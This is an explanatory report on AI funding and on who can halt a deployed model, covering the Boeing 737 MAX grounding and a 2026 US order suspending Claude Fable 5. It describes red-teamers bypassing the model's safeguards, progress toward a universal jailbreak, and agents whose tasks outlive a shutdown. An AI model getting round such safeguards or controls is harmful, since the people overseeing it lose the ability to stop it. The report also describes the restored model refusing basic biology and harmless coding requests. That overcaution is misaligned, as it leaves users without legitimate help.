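# Private and government investment in AI, and who can stop a dangerous AI system after deployment

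## Who pays for AI and who is able to switch it off

The leading artificial intelligence systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and the computing needed to train one usually costs more than $100 million. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and run them. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to users outside the company, through its own app or through a connection that other firms build into their products. Governments buy access to these models, test some of them and regulate them in part, but seldom own them.

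A deployed model can turn out to be dangerous. It might help somebody break into a computer network, or do harm that nobody requested, particularly when it works as an agent, meaning a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line with little human direction. Somebody then has to stop it, which can mean anything from blocking one function to withdrawing the model altogether. That might be the developer, the company whose servers run the model, a court, a regulator or a head of government. Paying for the technology does not necessarily give someone the power to stop it, so investment figures alone are not enough to identify who can.

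### Public and private money

The most commonly cited figures come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) compares about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion in US private AI investment in 2025 alone. The public money averages about $1.7 billion a year, so the private figure is about 168 times larger.

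The arithmetic is right, but the ratio is not very informative because it compares a public average going back to 2013, when the government awarded about $80 million, with the largest year on record for private investment. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026) puts US private investment at $757.3 billion for 2013 to 2025. Excluding 2025 leaves about $471 billion for the twelve years that the public figure covers, or 23 times the public total. In 2024 alone, private investors put in roughly $110 billion (calculated from the 2025 growth rate) and the government awarded about $5.9 billion, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Private investment is far larger by any of these measures, but it is around twenty times larger when the same years are compared.

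Even with the years aligned, the two totals measure different kinds of money. The public total of $20.4 billion covers only awards to outside parties: $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in ordinary contracts, and about $650 million in "other transaction agreements", a flexible form of deal that agencies use outside the ordinary purchasing rules. It is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out the salaries of government scientists and the cost of computers that agencies run for themselves. Classified contracts would not normally appear in the public procurement database behind the figures either. That gap could be large, because the Department of Defense accounts for 73% of the contracts and other transaction agreements that Stanford HAI did find.

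Stanford HAI's measure of private investment counts financing events, such as venture capital rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It includes makers of medical software and drones as well as frontier developers, but excludes what large companies spend on their own data centres. This capital expenditure is larger than everything above. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that, as of first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion that year. Adding that sum to private investment would count some dollars twice, because AI companies spend much of their investors' money on rented cloud capacity, and the cloud companies build data centres partly to earn that rent.

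European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over the same twelve years. The United Kingdom awarded $1.6 billion of this, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. The European total is too low because Stanford HAI had no systematic data on European grants, and grants make up more than three-quarters of the American total. But the contract figures may also overstate spending, because many of the contracts are multi-year umbrella agreements with a published ceiling that governments may never reach. For comparison, private investors put $20.9 billion into European AI companies in 2025. China is hard to fit into this division between public and private money because the state both supervises AI companies and finances them through its own investment funds.

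Industry was already outspending the state when these data series begin in 2013. Governments had paid for much of the early research on AI, through universities and defence agencies, but worldwide corporate investment (a wider measure that includes mergers and share offerings) stood at $14.6 billion that year. By 2024, the US government's yearly awards had grown about seventyfold, from almost nothing, while worldwide corporate investment had grown about seventeenfold. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation each give out around 40% of the grants, and the median grant is $304,000, which is enough for a university group to study a frontier model but not to train one. The state most likely fell behind because the price of a single frontier model rose far beyond the size of a research grant.

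### What the money buys

Privately owned clusters make up most of the world's large-scale computing capacity for AI, although governments have been building too. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or part-public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, compared with 41 in North America and 85 in China. Many public bodies also use private clusters through commercial cloud services, whose owners can turn the machines off.

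The money also pays for the staff who know how a given system behaves and for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so stopping it depends more on who holds the weights than on who owns any particular building.

Less obviously, investment in a model also buys evidence about how it behaves. Before release, the developer has the results of its own tests. After release, it has records of what users asked and how the model responded. An outsider who suspects that a model is dangerous usually has to investigate by experimenting with it. The result for agents, according to the legal scholar Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, is that the regulated firm itself largely judges whether the evidence is bad enough to justify a stop.

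Some governments have set up testing bodies to close this gap. The best documented is the UK's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and it can examine leading models before their release. Its budget of £66 million a year is generous for public research, but American private investors put that much into AI companies about every three hours in 2025.

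The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for the spending: developers do their own safety research but follow no common standard of quality, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, made the first point in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that companies cannot "mark their own homework". The same article describes a case where the arrangement worked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The British institute was the only non-American government body given access to test it, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

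Whether £66 million is enough depends on what good tests cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute told developers and policymakers in July that any estimate of a model's cyber risk depends on the computing budget behind the test, and that the most informative tests may be expensive. A poorly funded tester can therefore wrongly report that a model is safe.

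The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works more closely with the companies, but it can access their models only with their consent. Perez recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements survived the reorganisation of 2025, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. Voluntary agreements are a reasonable way to obtain models for testing from companies that want to cooperate, but a weak one when a company expects the results to prevent a product launch.

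### The chain behind a deployed model

Several firms and people share control over a running model, and each can switch off something. For example, a bank might offer its customers an AI assistant. A developer trained the model, a cloud company owns the servers that run it, and a chip supplier sold the processors in those servers. The bank, as the business customer, built the assistant and gave it permission to look up accounts. A user types the request.

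| Party | What it controls | What it can switch off | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, customer accounts, safety filters | One function, one account, or the whole model on servers it controls | Copies of the weights that others already hold |
| Cloud company | Servers and network connections | Every model on its own machines | The same model at another cloud company |
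| Chip supplier | Future deliveries | Growth in capacity | Chips already in use |
| Business customer | Its own product and the permissions it gave the model | That product | The model in everyone else's products |
| User | A session and personal accounts | One task | Everything else |

The developer has the most power to stop a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. Every request has to reach those servers, so the operator can refuse all requests or only some, for instance by blocking questions about one subject or closing the accounts of one group of customers. The chip supplier has the least power in the short run, because its main option for now is to withhold future shipments. Researchers have proposed building off-switches into the processors, which would give the supplier more control.

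Perez argues that the developer, business customer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it. Halting the model does not recall an instruction that the agent has already sent, or cancel a task that it has scheduled on someone else's computer. Stopping the system completely requires dealing with each of these separately. The person nearest to the danger may also have no way to stop the system, whereas anyone can press the emergency stop button on an escalator. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent controlling a connected oven lets it overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account on the system.

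When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The developer can later withdraw the version on its own servers and delete the files from its own site, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. A court that orders one holder to delete a copy leaves the rest untouched. Authorities can still put pressure on the large hubs through which most people find and run open-weight models. European law already takes this approach with search engines. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search company may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name, even when the newspaper page it leads to lawfully stays online. A similar order against the biggest hosts of an open-weight model would make the model harder to get but would not switch it off.

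### Legal power is separate from technical means

The table above lists the technical means that a stop requires: control of the servers, accounts, chips or weights. Legal power, by contrast, is the authority to order a stop and to enforce the order against a company that does not want to comply. Perez considers both, and also asks what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Much confusion about "kill switches" comes from assuming that having the technical means also settles the questions of authority, evidence and knowledge.

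Car regulation shows that the legal power to stop an AI system and the technical means to do it can belong to different parties. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator used its legal power to recall about two million Teslas over a steering feature. Tesla, which had the connection to the cars, sent out a software update that added driver warnings and restricted the feature, and every car stayed on the road. California's motor vehicle department had needed less help from the manufacturer two months earlier, when it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian.

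Legal powers to stop a dangerous activity also vary in strength. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close it; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can act on its own authority for up to sixty days when a lawsuit would be impracticable. European law on major industrial hazards goes further and requires governments to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient. A power that requires going to court first is of little use against an AI system that can do its damage within hours.

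In ordinary times, the company that pays for an AI model mostly decides whether it runs. Its investment gives it the servers and the weights, so it can stop the model at any time and for any reason, or leave it running. Nobody outside the company has that ability. But paying for a model does not give a company the right to refuse a government order. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Legislatures create legal power by passing statutes, which cost very little compared with a data centre.

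A government that spends little on AI may still find its power to stop a system hard to use because it lacks evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked it because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second with the same effect, so the ruling did not end its power to act. An AI regulator that tried to halt a whole class of models because one of them had misbehaved could expect a similar challenge, and the evidence it needed to respond would be on the companies' servers.

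### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner is the clearest test of the claim that whoever pays for a technology decides whether to stop it. Boeing, a private company, developed the plane. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

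The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and barred everyone else from flying it in US territory. It took effect immediately, though aircraft already in the air could finish their flights. The FAA acted before it had found a cause, because new information from the Ethiopian wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, along with refined satellite data on its path, pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash. The statute required only an emergency that called for immediate action. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had sixty days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

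The FAA was the last of the main aviation authorities to ground the MAX, after China on 11 March and the European regulator on 12 March. Boeing did not resist when the FAA acted on 13 March. Business Jet Traveler reported the company's statement that it had itself recommended a temporary suspension to the FAA that day, while keeping "full confidence" in the aircraft. Because Boeing agreed to the grounding, the case provides little evidence of what happens when a manufacturer refuses.

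The twenty months that followed are better evidence, because Boeing could not decide when they would end. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists what happened before they did. Investigators and review panels identified seven safety issues. Boeing submitted a new software architecture that used both flight control computers at once, and tests of how it handled failures ran until August 2020. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests, the FAA audited how Boeing had developed the software, and the FAA and Boeing carried out a certification flight test. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe joined the FAA in evaluating pilot training. The head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, took the training and then flew the aircraft for two hours.

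An advisory board with members from NASA and the US Air Force, none of whom had taken part in the original certification, also reviewed Boeing's fixes. A separate panel, with experts from nine foreign authorities including China's and Indonesia's, examined how the FAA had approved the flight control system.

The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020 in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Each aircraft in the existing US fleet needed specified corrections before it could fly again, airlines had to complete maintenance and new pilot training, and the FAA reserved the inspection of every newly built MAX for itself. The return depended on proof that the danger was gone. As Perez points out, the FAA had set no date for it and did not make it wait for the accident investigations to finish; the Ethiopian one was still open.

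### What aviation regulators had and AI regulators lack

The FAA could act in three days because Congress had given it an emergency power long before the MAX existed. But Perez finds no US legal instrument written for AI that gives officials the power to halt a system in operation, so an official who wants to halt one has to use a law written for another purpose.

Aviation also requires prior permission. A design needs the regulator's approval, each aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness, and an airline needs a certificate to carry passengers. A regulator can stop an activity by withdrawing the approval or certificate, and the company then has to prove its case to get it back. An American AI developer needs no federal licence to release a model, so the government has to show that the model is dangerous, while the developer holds most of the relevant records.

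Evidence was easier to get after the 2019 Boeing crash in Ethiopia than it is when an AI system causes harm. Ethiopian investigators could collect the wreckage from a field, satellites had tracked the flight without Boeing's help, and accident investigators in several countries had legal standing. For an AI system, the comparable evidence is logs and weights, which outside investigators can see if the company agrees or a law compels it to share them. The testing bodies in London and Washington know a great deal, but they learned much of it from models that companies chose to hand over.

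Airliners are also easy to find. Regulators knew how many 737 MAX aircraft existed and who operated them, and nobody could fly one in secret or copy one overnight. A hosted model is roughly comparable, since it runs in known data centres controlled by a few firms, but an open-weight model is not.

The process for returning grounded aircraft to service is the part of the aviation system that AI law has copied least. The FAA's order started a process of diagnosis, repair, independent checks and conditional return, and Perez finds no counterpart in AI governance. Without one, a government that halts a model has to improvise the conditions for bringing it back. It may require too little under commercial pressure, or, if it is nervous, keep a useful system offline without setting a standard the company could meet.

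The FAA had itself certified the MAX through a flawed process, and it grounded the plane only after the second crash, more than four months after the first. Regulators could still limit the damage at that pace because aircraft of one type crash one at a time, and each crash is public within hours. But a fault in a hosted AI model reaches every customer at once, and an agent may finish its work before anyone outside the company knows something has gone wrong.

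## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use its strongest models to find and repair flaws in software. Both were hosted models, so customers never held the weights. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

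### Who raised the alarm

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents out Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon researchers found a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, while testing Fable 5, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

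Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. It is less clear how deliberate Amazon's warning was. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe a remark that came up almost by accident. But according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

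Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of access. Earlier in the year, the administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to receive the first Mythos model. Anthropic then added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that it rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

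### The ninety minutes

Several news outlets reported that the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to take the models down. The most detailed account comes from a source at Anthropic, who told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, set the deadline and gave no details of the threat. That deadline would have passed at 2.30 pm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written directive arrived at 5.21 pm, and users lost Fable 5 at about 10 pm. The ninety-minute deadline was therefore a spoken demand that Anthropic did not meet, separate from the timetable for complying with the written order. Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentions it.

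The two sides also disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a national security threat. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, drawing on Reuters, describes about a day of discussions involving Bessent, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director. If the officials are right, the deadline followed a negotiation and cannot have been a complete surprise.

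The telephone demand was only a request, which Anthropic could and did refuse. Lutnick's letter had legal power behind it and warned of criminal and civil penalties, and the company complied in under five hours.

### How export law reached a hosted model

Export controls restrict the goods, software and technical information that leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system for products with both civilian and military uses. It issues the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company needs a licence to export a controlled item to a restricted destination or customer.

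BIS normally changes these rules in public, but it can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually to block sales to particular customers in China. Anthropic's letter was of the same kind but much broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

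The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Sharing it with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Canada unless she is a lawful permanent resident. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

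Commerce did not publish the directive, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second ground fits the order badly, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries and the order covered every country. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

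Then there is the question of what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three candidates:

- **The weights.** These are the easiest to defend as controlled technology, but they stay on servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The model's answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted.
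- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted in practice, and it has the weakest support in existing rules.

BIS had previously taken the opposite position on access. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

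The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so it can hardly deny that access to a model reveals some of its technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Its rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct the source code from it.

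Experts' views of the order ranged from lukewarm to hostile. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming the government would have lost, because courts give it leeway on national security. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the case for the order, which is that officials who fear a bypass could hand foreigners a cyber capability should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This approach is sensible in an emergency if the technical review does follow.

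### Why Americans lost access too

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. American citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the order took effect at once, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and every mistake would have exposed it to penalties. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, the company had only an email address, an internet address and a registration form that does not ask about citizenship. Users can disguise their location with cheap software, and an American can forward an answer to a friend abroad.

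Withdrawing the models from everyone was the only safe way to comply, and it was technically easy. Amazon removed both models from its cloud for all customers at Anthropic's request, according to the trade site The State of AI. Anthropic's other models, including the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

It is unclear whether officials foresaw that an order addressed only to foreigners would take the models offline for everyone, but they had spent much of the day asking for the models to come down. The order had this effect because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Companies may later be able to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, already advises businesses to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which of their tools use frontier models. A developer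 that had already checked its customers' citizenship could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and could keep serving Americans however dangerous the model was.

The method also requires an American company that still controls the model, so it would not have worked on an open-weight model. The regulations even exempt software already in wide circulation.

### What the bypass showed

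The administration and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, said that it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration that the company had reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a bypass.

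In its second statement, on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic had by then tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

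These tests are good evidence that an attacker would have gained little from what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic does not describe how it presented the flaws to the weaker models, which matters because a tester who knows where a flaw is can point a modest model at the right few lines. Searching a large body of code without a hint is much harder, and the ability to do it is what made the first Mythos model alarming.

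Outside opinion was divided. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer. Anthropic had given her the report, but her point holds regardless, because people repairing a program and people attacking it both start by looking for its flaws.

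Britain's AI Security Institute had also been testing Fable 5. Xander Davies leads its red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses. In a post of 9 June quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Within hours his team could extract harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Nobody has shown that the order relied on this work. Anthropic's claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak may still have been true, but "narrow" describes Amazon's finding better than it describes the overall state of Fable 5's defences.

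Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, this is the most awkward evidence the department faces, because its own experts thought highly of the safeguards it had treated as a reason for an emergency order. Strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model this capable, but if that was the government's reasoning, it should have said so.

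Hoefer gives the clearest explanation of why the two sides talked past each other. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or only whether the model has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic addressed the first question, in effect assessing the bypass rather than the model behind it. An administration official came closer to the second when he told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell below the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at or above that bar would have to go through the administration.

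Both approaches have drawbacks. Restricting a capability that is already widespread hurts American companies and does little to keep it from an enemy. But nobody can recall a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer adds that the broader test is easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every other model can do, but that nearly every frontier model could fail it.

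Based on the public evidence, Amazon's finding alone was a weak reason to withdraw a model worldwide. The British results and the strength of the underlying model would have made a better case, but the government never made that case publicly.

### The terms of the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had ended without a result by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. They also mention press reports that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said before the order that it could not promise this, and many security experts agree that no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

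Access came back first for the more dangerous version. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff as well. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. (On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.)

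Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the eighteen-day standoff to a single new safety filter, a classifier Anthropic trained that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes complaints within days that the model was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code.

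Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which the company and the government had lacked in their June dispute. The draft scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it.

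Commerce published no list of conditions, so it is not clear which of these promises the government required. Lutnick said the order was reversed because two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The steps resembled a faster version of the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service, though the aviation regulator had published its conditions and brought in outside reviewers. The only government check Anthropic named was by CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order.

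Despite its wealth, Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, even if it believed it would win in court. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale, as could the risk that the government would switch off the company's models again.

### Customers, allies and a lawsuit that ended early

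Anthropic had almost no notice of the order and gave its customers none. The State of AI reports that running sessions failed and that new requests went to a weaker model. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products could switch to Opus 4.8, though Greenberg Traurig warned them to check first whether contracts or industry rules required approval for the change. The models had been out for only three days, which probably limited the damage.

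One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the directive set aside. The American company makes software for litigation lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that it could not later regain ground lost in such a fast-moving market. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the main legal point, that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. When The Next Web (2026) asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

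Legion dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The controls had ended a week after the complaint, much faster than a court normally decides a disputed question of statutory power. No judge has ruled on whether Commerce may treat access to a hosted model as an export. The department can send another letter at any time, and if that order ends as quickly, it may also escape review. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute. Members of Congress later responded to the case with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

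Foreign governments had no comparable way to object. Many had been asking for Mythos since April so they could protect their own networks, and the order made no exception for allies. At the G7 summit in France, held during the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules, with President Trump in the room. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it was still negotiating wider access for Glasswing's foreign members. *Fable's Return and Fallout* concludes, as a foreign government might, that a country that depends on American models has good reason to build its own or find a less restrictive supplier.

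### Whether restricting a model restricts speech

American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The best-known case concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wrote in the early 1990s and wanted to publish online. Bernstein sued because the government classed strong encryption as a munition and, according to the news site SAN, would have required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence first.

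A federal judge agreed with him that code is speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in 1999 and held the limits on publishing unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but regulators loosened the rules before it could. The case ended on a technicality a few years later without a final appellate judgment, though people often cite *Bernstein* as having settled that the government cannot license code.

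Bernstein's case also resembles Fable 5's less than it seems to. Bernstein wanted to publish a program that other cryptographers could read and learn from, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells the use of them. Courts have protected code when it resembled ordinary communication and its expressive value outweighed its function. Weights are billions of numbers that no human can read as an argument, and SAN cites Rozenshtein's view that distributing them does not automatically deserve the same protection as distributing research papers or readable source code.

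An order that bars someone from receiving the model's answers looks more like a restriction on speech than an order about its weights does, because the answers are mostly text that a person asked for and reads. The government could respond that working attack code is a tool in any form, but that would not explain why foreigners should also be denied help with harmless tasks, such as writing a cookbook.

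No court has considered this argument about Fable 5, because Legion made no First Amendment claim. Legion did make a related argument that Fable 5 qualified as "informational materials," which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers to protect the free flow of information. But as Harvard Law Review's analysis points out, Commerce relied on the export control act, which does not contain that exemption.

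Anthropic could also have argued that the order was retaliation. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, and in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, federal judge Rita Lin had already found that Anthropic would probably succeed on such a claim. The defence secretary's public delight at the export order would have helped Anthropic's case, as would the lack of a similar letter to any other developer. The government would have answered that no other developer had released a model as capable as Fable 5. A company claiming retaliation does not have to show that weights or answers count as speech, but it must prove the government's motive. The claim would not help a developer on good terms with the administration.

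## The US government as customer and negotiator

The Commerce Department could force Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 because it had a law to invoke, although the law fitted the case badly. Officials without such a law can still refuse to buy a company's products, or make a request without saying what will happen if the company declines. The US government did both in 2026. It excluded Anthropic from military work after a dispute over the limits on Anthropic's models, and it persuaded OpenAI to hold back a new model for twelve days. In September it persuaded six companies to sign a one-page set of safety promises.

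### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models when the two sides began renegotiating the terms of use. *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, traces the breakdown in talks to Anthropic's refusal to accept the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5.01 pm on Friday 27 February to reach an agreement, but the deadline passed without one.

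President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Both men made these announcements on social media and cited no legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) point out in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*.

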